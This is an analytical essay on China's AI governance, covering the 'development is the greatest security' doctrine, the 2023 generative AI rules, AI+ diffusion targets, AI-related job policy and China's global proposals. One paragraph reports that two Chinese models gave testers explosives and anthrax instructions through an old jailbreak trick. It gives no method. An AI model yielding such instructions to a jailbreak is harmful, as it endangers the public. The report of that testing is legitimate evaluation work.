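# China's development-first framing of AI governance

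## The doctrine that development is the greatest security

China's government wants artificial intelligence (AI) to raise productivity, renew old industries and make the country less dependent on foreign technology. Since 2022 it has also issued binding rules for AI services. Outside observers often call this policy "development-first". In their view, growth and catching up with the United States come first, and safety matters mainly because accidents and disorder would interrupt them. Alex Colville, a researcher at the China Media Project, made the criticism more sharply in late 2025: when national interests and global safety conflict, "expect China first, not safety first".

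Chinese officials use the formula "equal emphasis on development and security" (发展和安全并重) rather than the label. The formula appears in Article 3 of the Cyberspace Administration of China's *生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法* (2023), the country's rules on generative AI, and in the *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), which China addressed to the rest of the world. In *Remarks at the Convening on AI and Human Development*, Sun Xiaobo (2026), who coordinates AI affairs at the Foreign Ministry, explained it with the familiar image of development and security as the two wings of a bird, neither of which should be neglected. He added that without security there will be no development at all.

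The dispute is therefore about whether development serves security, security serves development, or the two matter equally. The formula cannot settle this, because an official can cite it to support either a subsidy or a ban. It is more useful to look at the reasoning behind the formula and at which aim has given way when the two conflicted.

### One word for safety and security

The Chinese word in all these phrases is *anquan* (安全), which means both safety (protection from accidents) and security (protection from deliberate harm). Translators have to choose between the two, and their choices vary. In a July 2025 history of Chinese AI policy, Scott Singer and Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, call the same technical standard "Basic Security Requirements" in the main text and "Basic Safety Requirements" in a note. Sun's English text uses both words in its promise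 of "safe, secure and controllable" AI.

In Chinese politics, *anquan* also covers the security of Communist Party rule. Until late 2022, according to Singer and Sheehan, "AI safety" in China largely meant control over content. An official who promises *anquan* may be referring to a chatbot's remarks about Taiwan or to a system that escapes human control.

Five bodies write most of the relevant texts. The State Council, China's cabinet, issues the national plans, including the August 2025 Opinions on spreading AI through the economy. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) is the economic planning agency. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) began as a regulator of internet content and now also oversees data, cybersecurity and algorithms. The Foreign Ministry presents China's positions abroad. TC260, a standards committee with close ties to the CAC, turns general rules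 into technical requirements.

### A sentence from 2014

The slogan that development is the greatest security goes back to a speech, unrelated to AI, that China's president, Xi Jinping, gave at a summit on Asian security in Shanghai on 21 May 2014. In the speech, *New Asian Security Concept For New Progress in Security Cooperation*, Xi (2014) called for security that is common, comprehensive, cooperative and sustainable. In the part on sustainable security, he said, "For most Asian countries, development means the greatest security". Just before that, he had called development the foundation of security "and security the precondition for development", so he presented each as dependent on the other from the start.

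The statement that development is the greatest security came during a territorial dispute. China had recently placed an oil rig near the Paracel Islands, and rioters in Vietnam were attacking Chinese businesses. Cohen (2014), in *'Development is the Key to Peace'*, read the statement as a new definition of security that made maritime disputes secondary to trade. Cohen doubted that trade would dispel the anger, but conceded that the disputes had hardly slowed economic integration.

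On the theory page of the party's newspaper, People's Daily, Li Fei and Huang Jing of Xiamen University (2025) quote Xi as saying that development is the greatest security, without the earlier qualifier about most Asian countries. They also state, as general doctrine, that "not developing is the greatest insecurity" (不发展是最大的不安全). This second wording goes further because it ranks the danger of not developing above every other danger.

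No official text seems to apply either wording of the doctrine to AI by name, but commentators have. Li and Huang mention AI only once, listing AI safety among public-safety tasks that include floods and forest fires. In July 2023, Zhang Linghan, a prominent Chinese scholar of AI, used the negative version in the title of an article on the generative AI rules. It appeared again in October 2026 in the headline of Caixin's *对话龚克* (2026), an interview with the scientist Gong Ke. Gong's argument was milder than the headline. He said that one cannot demand absolute safety and stand still, so regulators should be agile, and engineers should build ethical norms into their designs and monitor models throughout their life.

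Officials come close to the slogan. At a meeting of Chinese and Southeast Asian ministers in September 2026, Chen Gang, the party secretary of Guangxi, said that risk was no reason to give up developing AI, and that one has to learn to use the accelerator and the brake together. ifeng's *我们不能因为有风险而放弃人工智能的发展* (2026) reported that the first of these claims became one of the meeting's five points of consensus. That claim is still weaker than the slogan, because someone can oppose giving up AI over its risks without believing that stagnation is the greatest risk.

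### From growth to security, step by step

Xi offered images of trees and rivers more than an argument, but the argument can be spelled out. Poverty threatens a country by breeding unrest, and technological dependence threatens it by letting other states cut off what it needs. Growth reduces both threats and so adds to security. For a country that is poor or dependent enough, it may add more than anything else could.

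Applied to AI, the doctrine is mainly about dependence on foreign technology. In October 2022 Washington restricted the export of advanced chips to China. Singer and Sheehan recount that the controls looked at the time like a major and perhaps existential risk to Chinese AI. Chinese stockpiles, and chips that Nvidia designed to comply with the rules, limited their effect at first. If dependence is the threat, then building Chinese models and chips quickly is itself a security measure. *推进全球人工智能安全治理的中国方案及战略实践* (Liu and Xu, 2025) makes a similar argument. It applies the four adjectives of the 2014 speech to AI, and it puts faster development of China's own AI first in its list of what the country has done for global AI safety.

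This argument is persuasive for harms that wealth and self-sufficiency reduce. A country with its own chips is harder to coerce, and a richer one can spend more on hospitals or secure networks. The argument is much weaker for harms that grow with AI capability. If a model can find weaknesses in a power grid, a better model will probably find more of them, and the reasoning above doesn't explain why faster progress would lower that risk.

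Colville gives the example of DeepSeek-R1 and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, both products of China's success in catching up, which gave testers instructions for making explosives and anthrax. The testers used a trick that had worked on ChatGPT three years earlier and that OpenAI had long since blocked. These were informal tests of models from 2025, so they are poor evidence about Chinese models today, but they do show that models can catch up in capability without gaining the same safeguards.

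A defender of the slogan could answer that defence needs capability too, since a country that falls behind will have to guard its networks with worse models or with somebody else's. That is a fair point about attacks from outside, but it applies far less to loss of control, the risk that AI systems act in ways people can no longer direct or stop. In that case the danger comes from the country's own system. Part of the problem is the word *anquan*, which in 2014 meant the security of states but in AI policy must also mean the safety of a machine. A claim that is true of state security may not be true of machine safety.

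*理论视野下的安全与发展*, by Jie Dalei, gives a fuller account of how development and security relate, though it discusses states in general, not AI. Jie, who teaches international relations at Peking University, first argues that the two reinforce each other, because wealth is the basis of power and economic life is impossible in a war of all against all. The party has told planners to "coordinate" development and security since October 2020, when it wrote the phrase into its guidelines for the five-year plan. Jie points out that this would be unnecessary if the two only reinforced each other, and that the need arises because resources are limited. The Soviet Union put too much into heavy and military industry, which hurt it in the long run. Spare capacity makes an economy more resilient but less efficient.

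Jie adds that when a country grows strong, other states become alarmed and try to hold it back, while its own idea of what it needs to feel secure keeps expanding. The slogan covers only the way development and security reinforce each other. The American chip controls look like an example of this reaction. If so, China's progress helped cause the dependence that further progress is meant to end.

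China's official position does recognise a limit. On 29 August 2025 the Politburo, the party's top leadership body, called it a bottom line that development must not come at the expense of safety. Li and Huang quote the wording in People's Daily, and set the reform-era maxim that development is the "hard truth" beside a newer one, that security is a hard truth as well. This rules out reading the slogan to mean that any growth justifies any risk, but it leaves open how much risk is too much. The Politburo's phrase is about the economy and society in general, and it includes no threshold that a regulator could apply to an AI model.

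### How the weighting has moved since 2017

In practice the balance has shifted several times. Singer and Sheehan attribute the shifts to how strong China's leaders believe the country's AI to be and how well the economy is doing. The leaders loosen the rules and use the technology for growth when they feel behind, and reassert control when they feel strong.

The "Go-Go Era", in their terms, ran from 2017 to early 2020. It opened with a State Council plan to make China a global leader in AI by 2030. The Ministry of Science and Technology led the effort, and there was very little regulation. Chinese start-ups attracted 48 percent of the world's equity funding for AI start-ups in 2017, up from 11 percent the year before. The "Crackdown Era" followed and lasted until late 2022. The economy grew by 8.4 percent in 2021, Chinese firms dominated the world market for facial recognition, and the leadership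 judged that China was strong enough for strict regulation. Regulators fined the e-commerce company Alibaba $2.8 billion, while the CAC wrote rules for recommendation algorithms and deepfakes.

ChatGPT's release in November 2022 shook that confidence while the economy was faltering. Growth fell to 3.1 percent in 2022, and youth unemployment reached 21.3 percent in June 2023. During this "Catch-Up Era" the leadership gave up some control for speed, and the NDRC gained influence while the CAC lost it. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, restored official confidence when it released its R1 model in early 2025, but the economy stayed weak, and venture capital for Chinese AI start-ups fell by almost half in the first quarter. Singer and Sheehan call the period since then the "Crossroads Era", because for the first time their two drivers point in opposite directions.

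The pattern is plausible, but it rests on only four periods, and Singer and Sheehan identified it in hindsight. It also provides no forecast for the present period, as they more or less admit. The evidence since they wrote is mixed. The State Council's Opinions of August 2025 promote AI across the whole economy, but Sun told the August 2026 meeting that China was speeding up its AI legislation and that Xi had called in July for AI to always remain under human control.

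The "control" that swings in Singer and Sheehan's account is chiefly the party's hold over information and companies, which is only one part of *anquan*. A crackdown on Alibaba is weak evidence of whether anyone is guarding against accidents.

### The generative AI rules of 2023

The rules on generative AI (systems that produce text, images, sound or video) illustrate the Catch-Up Era. A draft that the CAC published on 11 April 2023 would have required developers to ensure the "truth, accuracy, objectivity, and diversity" of their training data and outputs, a standard that Singer and Sheehan describe as effectively impossible to meet. Scholars held roundtables and proposed softer wording, and large technology companies, particularly Baidu, quietly lobbied for it. On 13 July the CAC and six other bodies published the final text, which took effect on 15 August. The NDRC signed second, after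 the CAC, and signing order indicates influence in the Chinese bureaucracy.

The most important change narrowed the scope of the rules. The draft had covered the development as well as the use of generative AI products for the Chinese public. Article 2 of the final text covers services to the public in mainland China and exempts companies, universities and other institutions that develop or use the technology without offering it to that public. In *平衡与发展*, Duan, Cai and Jin (2023), lawyers at the firm Han Kun, expected this to lift much of the burden from developers at the research stage and to reassure businesses that wanted the technology for internal work. Han Kun's line-by-line comparison, *《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》与征求意见稿对比* (2023), shows that the drafters also deleted "code" from the kinds of content the rules name.

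The drafters also lightened the penalties by removing fines and the forced termination of services from Article 21, according to PwC's *《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》正式落地* (2023). Where no other law sets a penalty, regulators now ask for correction first, and they suspend a service if the provider refuses or the violation is serious.

Jia and Wang (2023), in *China's new regulation over Generative AI is less stringent than previously known*, called China's generative AI rules "much-more-supportive-than-expected" on the day they appeared. Kawashima (2025), in *中国生成AI規制における「規制と技術革新」の均衡点*, likewise describes an abrupt turn from control towards innovation. Zhang Linghan's article, which has the slogan in its title, came out the day after the rules.

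The content controls stayed binding. Article 4 of the *生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法* obliges providers and users to uphold "socialist core values". It prohibits content that incites subversion of state power, the overthrow of the socialist system or separatism, content that harms the national image, and more ordinary categories such as terrorism, pornography and false information. The final text is firmer than the draft on one point. Cai Peng's (2023) side-by-side comparison, *《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》对比稿*, shows that only the final version names protecting national security among the purposes in Article 1.

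The CAC did enforce its rules. Its teams audited how chatbots handled politically sensitive questions, and companies filed 238 generative AI services with the agency in 2024, up from 64 in 2023. Singer and Sheehan suggest that the party could still relax a little, partly because a chatbot answers one person at a time, so a slip about Tiananmen does less damage than a post that spreads to millions.

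The CAC's 2023 rules favored development over *anquan* by exempting research and internal use, but they did not loosen the part of *anquan* that concerns the party's own security. Research and internal use are also where a dangerous capability would first appear, before any member of the public could try the model. The exemption is weak evidence of intent, because the CAC wrote the rules to govern what the public sees, and Chinese discussion of catastrophic risk was only beginning. Still, a Chinese laboratory could train and test a model of any power outside these rules, as long as it kept the model from the public.

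## The AI+ initiative: spreading AI through the economy

AI+ (人工智能+, also written "AI Plus") is China's national programme to spread AI through the whole economy and society. Premier Li Qiang introduced it in March 2024 in the government work report, the annual speech on the cabinet's plans for the year. The name is modelled on "Internet Plus", a 2015 programme that encouraged old industries to move online. AI+ had no detailed national plan until the State Council issued *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025), usually known as the Opinions, which it dated 21 August and published on 26 August.

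In March 2026 the national legislature adopted the 15th Five-Year Plan, for 2026 to 2030, which includes AI+. The draft mentioned AI more than 50 times, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *15th Five Year Plan (2026-2030) mentions artificial intelligence*. In EUCLERA's English translation, *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*, economic development remains "our central task", and "ensuring both development and security" is the last of six core principles. This seems to rank development above security, but the phrase "our central task" reveals little about AI in particular, because the party has treated the economy as its central task since the late 1970s. The order of the principles may also reflect habit as much as priority.

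### Six fields and eight supports

The Opinions cover six fields of action. The State Council asks for many things in each, and the table gives one example per field.

| Field | One of the measures |
|---|---|
| Science and technology | Large models built for scientific research, with open scientific datasets |
| Industry | Drones, robots and AI-guided machinery for farms |
| Consumption | AI phones and computers, connected cars, robots and wearable devices |
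| People's livelihoods | AI health assistants for everyone, and help with diagnosis |
| Governance | AI in public tendering, including the supervision of bids |
| Global cooperation | Help for developing countries in building their own AI capacity |

The plan is broad even by the standards of Chinese plans. Under livelihoods, the State Council also wants AI to offer emotional comfort and companionship. Under governance, it wants more use of AI in public security and in "maintaining and shaping national security", so AI is a tool of *anquan* as well as a possible threat to it.

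Items 7 to 14 then set out eight supports: better models, more data, computing power, places to develop and test applications, open-source communities, trained people, policy and law, and security. Security is the last item before the closing instructions on who does what. In item 14, the State Council asks for protection against opaque models, hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) and algorithmic bias. It also asks for systems for monitoring, early warning and emergency response, with stricter management for riskier uses. There are a few shorter references to security elsewhere, such as a call in item 13 for new AI laws and better security assessments.

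The position proves little, since Chinese planners usually leave safeguards for the end. The lack of numbers is more telling. The State Council set a percentage and a year for adoption and nothing comparable for safety, such as a share of models that must pass a test or a level of capability at which a developer must stop. Item 14 also leaves out loss of control. The risks it names are mostly those of a product that works badly. That is a sensible list for a programme about using AI, but too short for one that may also make AI much more capable. (TC260's non-binding AI Safety Governance Framework covers more.)

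### What has to reach 70 percent

The State Council wants the penetration rate of "new generation smart terminal devices and intelligent agents" to exceed 70 percent by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. An agent is a program that carries out a task over several steps with little supervision. By 2035, the State Council wants China to have fully entered the stage of an intelligent economy and an intelligent society, but it sets no figure for that goal.

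Reports differ on what the 70 percent refers to. China Daily's *China issues guideline to accelerate 'AI Plus' integration across key sectors* (2025) applies the figure to devices and agents, as the Opinions do. But *'AI+' Initiative to Reshape Economy and Society* (Lin, 2025) gives it as more than 70 percent adoption of AI applications in six priority areas. That is a much bigger promise, because a hospital whose doctors all carry AI phones has plenty of new-generation devices but may not use AI in medicine at all.

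The misreading is understandable because the State Council's sentence begins with the six fields before turning to devices, and the Chinese original has 等 ("and so on") after "agents", which leaves the list open. There also seems to be no official method of measurement. The State Council did not specify whether to count people, firms or machines, or what makes a device "new-generation".

The choice of measure matters a great deal. In a hypothetical town of 1,000 adults, 750 might own a phone with a built-in agent, 400 might have used the agent in the past month, and 120 might have let it finish a task by itself, such as booking a train. Penetration would then be 75 percent by ownership, 40 percent by use and 12 percent by delegation. Among phones sold this year, it might be 95 percent. The town would already have passed the 2027 target by ownership, but would be only about a sixth of the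 way there by delegation.

Shipment figures suggest that, of these tests, a count of owners would be hard to meet, even with older devices included. According to Global Times' *China's core AI industry exceeds 1.2 trillion yuan* (2026), manufacturers shipped more than 100 million smart devices, including AI phones and computers, in the first half of 2026. At that pace, they would ship about 400 million over 2026 and 2027, for a population of 1.4 billion. A test based on the share of new sales would depend mainly on what manufacturers decide to put in their phones.

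The same problem affects the adoption figures that officials already publish. In December 2026 Xinhua's *China's AI evolving fast from pilot to application* (2026) cited NDRC data that put AI's penetration of "key industries" above 80 percent. At almost the same time Wei Wei, an official at the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT), told a conference that more than 30 percent of larger manufacturers had adopted AI. The two figures could both be true, because if 30 percent of firms in each industry use AI, a count by industry gives 100 percent and a count by firm gives 30 percent. But Xinhua did not list the industries or define penetration, so outsiders cannot check the 80 percent figure.

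### From the State Council to ministries, cities and firms

The Opinions contain no budget. The State Council made the NDRC the coordinator and told ministries and local governments to adapt the text to their own conditions. Ministries have since written plans for their sectors, and cities and provinces have written local ones.

The manufacturing plan has the most numbers. In its *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative*, MIIT and other agencies want the following by 2027:

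- three to five general-purpose large models in deep use in manufacturing
- 1,000 high-level industrial agents
- 100 high-quality industrial datasets
- 500 typical uses in wide circulation
- 1,000 benchmark firms for others to copy

CSET, the Georgetown University research centre that translated the plan, notes that the plan's appendices are unusually detailed about industries such as semiconductors and pharmaceuticals. The planners also want a secure supply of core AI technologies by 2027, which reflects a long-standing worry about dependence on other countries.

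The NDRC and the National Energy Administration set similar goals for energy in *Promoting the High-Quality Development of "Artificial Intelligence+" Energy* (2025). By 2027 they want at least five specialised models in use across power grids, power generation, coal, and oil and gas, as well as ten demonstration projects and 100 technical standards. One purpose is for AI to take over dangerous work in coal mines and on offshore rigs.

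The Ministry of Education's *"AI + Education" Action Plan* (2026) relies less on numerical targets. By 2030 the ministry wants AI taught at every stage of schooling, and it wants universities to make AI a basic course. It also plans large models for ideological and political education, so this plan, too, addresses the party's own security. Xinhua's *China looks to AI to sharpen software sector's competitive edge* (2026) reported that MIIT added a plan for the software industry in September 2026. The plan's goals for 2028 include AI development platforms at more than 20,000 large software firms, according to ChinaTechNews' *National 'AI Plus Software' Blueprint Promoted as China's State Council Accelerates Integration* (2026).

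Most of these targets count things that somebody can build and report, such as models, agents and datasets. A power company can announce a specialised model without running its grid any better. Even if every ministry met all its targets, that would not show that AI had raised productivity.

Local governments have an incentive to promise more than the centre asks. In its action plan of December 2025, Chongqing, a huge southwestern municipality, set targets of 70 percent for 2026 and 80 percent for 2027, a year ahead of the national schedule. Such early targets are easier to promise because nobody has defined what to count. For 2030, the Chongqing Municipal Government's *重庆市“十五五”人工智能发展规划* (2026) sets the same 90 percent target as the national plan, and also aims for an intelligent-economy industry worth more than 250 billion yuan.

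The state is supposed to provide some of the money. In item 13 of the Opinions, the State Council asks for more fiscal support, "patient capital" that can wait years for a return, and government procurement, which would make the state an early customer. In item 10, it asks for rules that tolerate errors when firms try out new applications. In *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan*, Chan (2026) told a US congressional committee that China has a new $138 billion national venture capital guidance fund, with robots and other AI for the physical world as a key target. China also has more than 30 national pilot bases, where firms can try out an application cheaply. At one in Jinan, the company Inspur Yunzhou is working on 20 demonstration uses for industrial software.

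It is doubtful whether this is enough. *China's Techno-Industrial Strategy in the Xi Era*, from the American research organisation RAND, describes fiscal constraints that are changing how Beijing conducts industrial policy, and mandates that pass costs on to firms in ways that are hard to measure. RAND also warns that centralisation may suppress the local experiments behind earlier successes. But if every city is left to experiment, many will probably build the same thing.

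### What AI has added to growth so far

China's AI industry is large and growing, according to official figures. Xinhua's *China issues guidelines to promote employment amid AI advances* (2026) reports that the core industry was worth more than 1.2 trillion yuan (about $180 billion) in 2025, and that more than 30 percent of manufacturers with yearly revenue of at least 20 million yuan had adopted AI by the end of that year. Wei also gave a figure of "more than 30 percent" in December 2026. Either adoption among these firms has changed little during the programme's first full year, or MIIT is still quoting an old number.

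The core AI industry's market size of 1.2 trillion yuan is equal to less than 1 percent of China's GDP, which is above 140 trillion yuan. The industry's true share is probably smaller, because GDP counts only value added.

The National Bureau of Statistics nevertheless presents AI as a new driver of growth. In October 2026 its spokesperson, Wang Guanhua, pointed to the demand that AI creates for chips, servers and smart devices (Liu, *AI applications expand, fueling China's economic growth*, 2026). Estimates from outside the government are more modest. In *AI如何拉动中国经济* (2026), the economist Lu Zhe put AI's contribution to GDP growth in 2025 and 2026 at about 0.3 to 0.5 percentage points, including its effects on suppliers and exports. If the economy grew by 4.6 percent in 2026, as Goldman Sachs expected, AI would account for roughly 7 to 11 percent of that growth. The bank's chief China economist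 thought the contribution might gradually fall (Central News Agency, *AI 產業難支撐中國經濟增速*, 2026).

That is useful but not enough to rescue the economy. Ji (2026), in *AI has boosted the US economy*, asked why AI had not made up for China's property crisis and cited an analyst who doubted that AI could fix China's economy the way it might fix the US economy. RAND argues more broadly that this kind of industrial policy does not resolve weak demand or weak productivity.

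No published figure yet shows that AI+ has raised productivity, which is the central economic claim for it. Lu's estimate and the statistics bureau's examples mainly concern making and selling AI, whereas AI+ is supposed to make the rest of the economy more efficient. Wang Ruomeng of the NDRC spoke of "enormous potential" for efficiency, but that is a forecast. It is still early, and gains from a general technology often arrive years after the spending.

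### Productivity or general intelligence

Analysts disagree about whether diffusion is Beijing's main aim. Several American laboratories are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could match people at almost any intellectual task. *Full Stack*, a 2025 study for RAND by Chan, Smith and colleagues, concluded that Chinese policymakers are not focused on winning a race to AGI, although some companies are, including DeepSeek. The study argues that policymakers want a resilient AI industry that raises productivity everywhere from factories to government offices.

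Chan made the same argument to Congress in April 2026 and partly explained it by Chinese laboratories' lack of advanced chips and capital. Alibaba planned to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years, while Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend a combined $650 billion in 2026 alone.

The Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* argues instead that frontier research and diffusion are two pillars of one strategy. The city of Beijing and two ministries backed an Institute for General Artificial Intelligence in 2020. In 2023 the city promised to explore "new paths toward AGI", and Shanghai started its own AGI programme in April 2025. The way People's Daily presented AI+ to the public lends this view some support. The host of its *'AI Plus' shapes a new form of intelligent economy* (2026) was Zhu Songchun, the institute's director.

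Part of the disagreement is over the Chinese term 通用人工智能, which can mean AGI in the American sense or just general-purpose AI. Some of Jamestown's evidence fits either meaning. Jamestown also treats the targets for agents in the 2025 Opinions as linked to AGI, although the State Council did not use the term there. Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026) calls the new plan the first consequential national policy document to mention AGI. If that is right, Jamestown was too early in calling AGI an explicit national goal in 2025, but may have been right that policy was moving that way.

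Chan's account fits the sector plans better, since their targets are for agents, datasets and devices. But if, as he suggests, a shortage of chips helps keep policymakers focused on diffusion, their aim could change once Chinese factories make enough chips. Item 14 of the Opinions, which addresses hallucinations and bias, would offer little protection if China were trying to build AGI.

### Jobs, and the first brake on adoption

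According to the doctrine, growth brings security partly because it relieves the poverty that breeds unrest. Singer argues in *How China's AI diffusion plan could backfire* that growth through AI could itself cause unrest. He accepts that the plan may fail because local governments are short of cash, compete wastefully with one another or run into technical bottlenecks. But he thinks success would pose the harder problem. If firms adopt AI quickly, old jobs may disappear before new ones replace them, and the state would have less time to react.

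Singer worries most about graduates. The *gaokao*, the national university entrance exam, gives young people from any background a chance at a good career, and many families organise years of their lives around it. A student who does well at 18 may find at 22 that AI has transformed their field. If a prestigious engineering degree no longer leads to a job, the government loses one of its better responses to inequality.

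Singer describes a mechanism but does not estimate how many jobs are at risk. The available figures don't measure how many jobs AI has removed, either. New postings for AI jobs on Maimai, a recruitment platform, rose 789 percent in the first seven months of 2026 from a year earlier, and China added 10.52 million urban jobs in nine months. Because growth is already weak, it would also be hard to distinguish workers replaced by AI from those who lost their jobs because their employers ran out of orders.

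The government has treated job losses as a real risk from the start. In the 2025 Opinions, the State Council asked for employment risk assessments and for the use of AI in dangerous or hard-to-fill jobs. It published a five-year employment plan in June 2026, and in October a vice minister, Li Zhong, announced an initiative on AI and employment, as Xinhua's *China to launch initiative to boost employment amid AI advances* (2026) reported. On 23 October, the State Council's General Office issued guidelines with 18 tasks, including training, unemployment support and an early-warning system for job losses.

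According to Yicai Global's *China Issues Guidelines to Mitigate AI's Impact on Jobs*, officials should introduce AI first where workers are scarce or conditions are hazardous, and carefully manage its "scope, pace, and intensity" in labour-intensive industries. The General Office also encourages companies to warn employees before deploying AI on a large scale. Cai Fang, a prominent labour economist, had argued that institutions should be ready before AI's impact arrives, since nobody knows how large it will be.

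This does limit diffusion, which counts against the crudest version of the development-first label. But the General Office only recommends advance notice, and in the same guidelines it calls for deeper implementation of AI+ as a way to create jobs. The caution is meant to protect livelihoods and social stability, which the party has long counted as part of *anquan*. Like the 2023 rules on generative AI, the guidelines cover how AI is used, not the training of more capable models.

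## China's proposals to the world, from the 2023 Initiative to a new organisation

China promoted its development-first approach to other governments before it had a detailed plan for AI+ at home. Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, and China has since added a UN resolution, an action plan and an international organisation in Shanghai. Chinese officials say at home that development makes China more secure, but abroad they present it as a matter of fairness, which implies that a state that keeps AI from others is treating them unjustly.

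### The eleven points of 2023

The Initiative has a preamble and eleven points. The preamble combines the formula of equal emphasis on development and security with the four adjectives from Xi's 2014 speech. The fourth point makes the main claim about development, that every country, whatever its size, strength or social system, has an equal right to develop and use AI. China therefore opposes ideological blocs, as well as technology monopolies and unilateral coercive measures that create barriers to development. The Initiative names no country, but Washington had restricted chip exports to China a year earlier.

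In this passage, China objects to "malicious" (恶意) obstruction of other countries' AI and "malicious" disruption of the supply chain, which leaves room for restrictions that a government can justify. American officials defend their chip controls as a matter of national security, so a reader who accepts the whole Initiative could still disagree with China about whether those controls violate it. The same is true of the controls China proposed in 2026.

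On sovereignty, China wants companies that offer AI abroad to obey local law. It also opposes the use of AI to manipulate public opinion or interfere in another country's politics and social system. A small country might welcome these positions as protection from foreign platforms, but they also protect the Communist Party's control over information.

In the Initiative's fifth point, China proposes a system for testing and assessing AI by level of risk, with different rules for different levels. It also asks developers to make their systems easier to explain and predict, and to keep AI under human control at all times. The Initiative does not set out any tests or thresholds, or provide for a body to check that these measures are followed.

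Even so, "development-first" is a poor description of the Initiative as a whole, because six of its eleven points mainly concern safeguards: misuse by terrorists and armies, risk testing, privacy, bias, ethics review, and technical tools against AI risks. The first point also makes social safety and respect for people's rights and interests a precondition for developing AI.

### One safety point in thirteen

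The balance is different in the *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2025), which China released at the World AI Conference (WAIC) in Shanghai on 26 July 2025. The table sorts the plan's 13 points by main subject.

| Group | Points | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Development | 1 opportunities, 2 innovation, 3 use across industries, 4 infrastructure, 5 open-source ecosystem, 6 data, 7 energy and environment, 9 public-sector use, 12 capacity-building | 9 |
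| Safety | 10 AI safety | 1 |
| Institutions | 8 standards, 11 the UN's Global Digital Compact, 13 governance with many stakeholders | 3 |

Some of this sorting is debatable. Point 7 is partly about limiting AI's use of energy and water, so a stricter count would leave eight points on development. The count also slightly understates safety, which other points mention briefly. For example, point 9 includes regular safety assessments of AI in public services, and point 12 suggests that countries recognise one another's safety assessments.

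In point 10, China asks for timely risk assessments, a widely recognised safety framework, tiered management and a system for testing AI. It wants countries to share information about threats and prepare for emergencies. It also asks for better data protection, more safety research, secure development standards, and ways to trace AI services to make misuse harder. The list is more practical than the 2023 list, especially on emergencies, but it has no deadlines and doesn't mention loss of control.

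China later dropped the 2023 Initiative's formula of equal emphasis, its references to terrorism and military use, and the explicit equal right to develop AI. It also dropped the demand for human control, although the more general "controllability" remains. The attack on blocs and malicious obstruction became a mild request to "reduce and remove technology barriers".

The additions are mostly practical, covering data, computing infrastructure, energy and adoption by governments. China also named "AI Plus", its domestic programme, as something for other countries to explore. Open source, previously mentioned only in a phrase, takes up most of point 5, although China called for the open flow only of "non-sensitive" technology. In 2023, China supported talks about a new AI body under the UN. By 2025, it was backing two specific UN mechanisms, a scientific panel and a regular dialogue between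 governments.

The kind of document probably explains much of this difference. A statement of principles has room for terrorism and ethics, while a plan for cooperation naturally lists projects. Western governments were also moving in the same direction. *Global Artificial Intelligence Governance Trends* (Yao, 2026), a report by a team at Fudan University in Shanghai, notes that the AI summits in Paris and India turned from safety towards innovation and investment, and that Britain and the United States renamed their AI safety institutes. So the Action Plan is weak evidence that China had come to care less about safety, but fairly good evidence of what it wanted to work on with other countries.

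### Unequal access as the injustice

China's foreign minister made the case for development most directly at a UN meeting in September 2024. Wang (2024), in *Promoting Development for All and Bridging the AI Divide*, called AI a common asset of humanity and said it must not become "a tool for maintaining hegemony". He added that countries should not put up walls or "decouple". At WAIC in July 2026, Xi spoke of preventing "historical injustice in AI" and criticised the "overstretching" of national security.

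China's reasoning seems to be that AI will drive growth, which poor countries need most, but that these countries lack the chips, data and trained people to take part. Being left out may harm them more than AI accidents would, and governance that only tries to prevent accidents ignores this. A government that restricts chips or models makes the harm worse. By this reasoning, export controls are a failure of governance, though Washington considers them one of its tools.

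The first half of the argument is strong. A country with no data centres gains little from another country's safety tests, and Yao plausibly warns that developing countries could remain suppliers of data and buyers of finished products for a long time. The argument is harder to defend when it turns to export controls. The American chip controls mainly target China, which already has some of the world's best AI laboratories, and lifting the controls would help those laboratories first. Most poor countries would still lack the money and electricity for large data centres.

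Yao answers that export controls and rival technology alliances also raise costs for smaller countries and limit their choices. That is reasonable, but China clearly has its own interest too. In Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, Alvin Wang Graylin names export controls and American blacklists of companies, rather than tariffs, as China's main grievance.

China can point to broad support for the capacity-building part of its proposals, which means helping countries acquire the skills and equipment to use AI. In July 2024 the UN General Assembly unanimously adopted a resolution on the subject. According to Wang, 143 states co-sponsored it, about three quarters of the UN's members. The United States did not oppose it either. The number of co-sponsors shows that governments want help with AI, but it is little evidence of how many consider chip controls unjust.

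After the resolution, Wang promised ten actions, including ten workshops, mainly for developing countries, by the end of 2025. A first workshop in Shanghai had already drawn participants from nearly 40 countries. He also proposed a "group of friends", an informal group of states that would support the work at the UN.

### The organisation launched in July 2026

China proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025 and launched it a year later. *Xi offers AI olive branch to the world* (Ng and Chan, 2026) reported that 29 countries signed the founding agreement, among them Pakistan, Russia and Kazakhstan. State media described WAICO as an intergovernmental organisation that promotes global AI governance. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy in Washington, saw it as China's answer to Pax Silica, a US-led group of countries that cooperate on AI supply chains.

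Xi's pledges at the launch were more concrete than anything in the earlier texts. China will provide 5,000 AI training places for developing countries over five years and give 30 countries access to a Chinese AI tool for early warnings of dangerous weather. The weather tool could save lives even in a country with no AI industry. The training offer is small, at 1,000 places a year, or about eight per country if China divides them among some 130 developing countries.

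On the same day, the NDRC and other departments published a cooperation plan covering eight areas, including data, computing power, open-source development, applications and training, according to the Shanghai government's *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (2026). The NDRC also released ten case studies of Chinese AI projects abroad, the third such collection in three years.

WAICO's powers are much less clear. In late 2025 the newsletter AI Safety in China called the proposal's details sparse, and the launch added few. The official descriptions and the pledges include no budget, no voting rule, and no power to bind members, inspect laboratories or test models. China itself has promised the training places and the weather tool, and it could provide both without WAICO.

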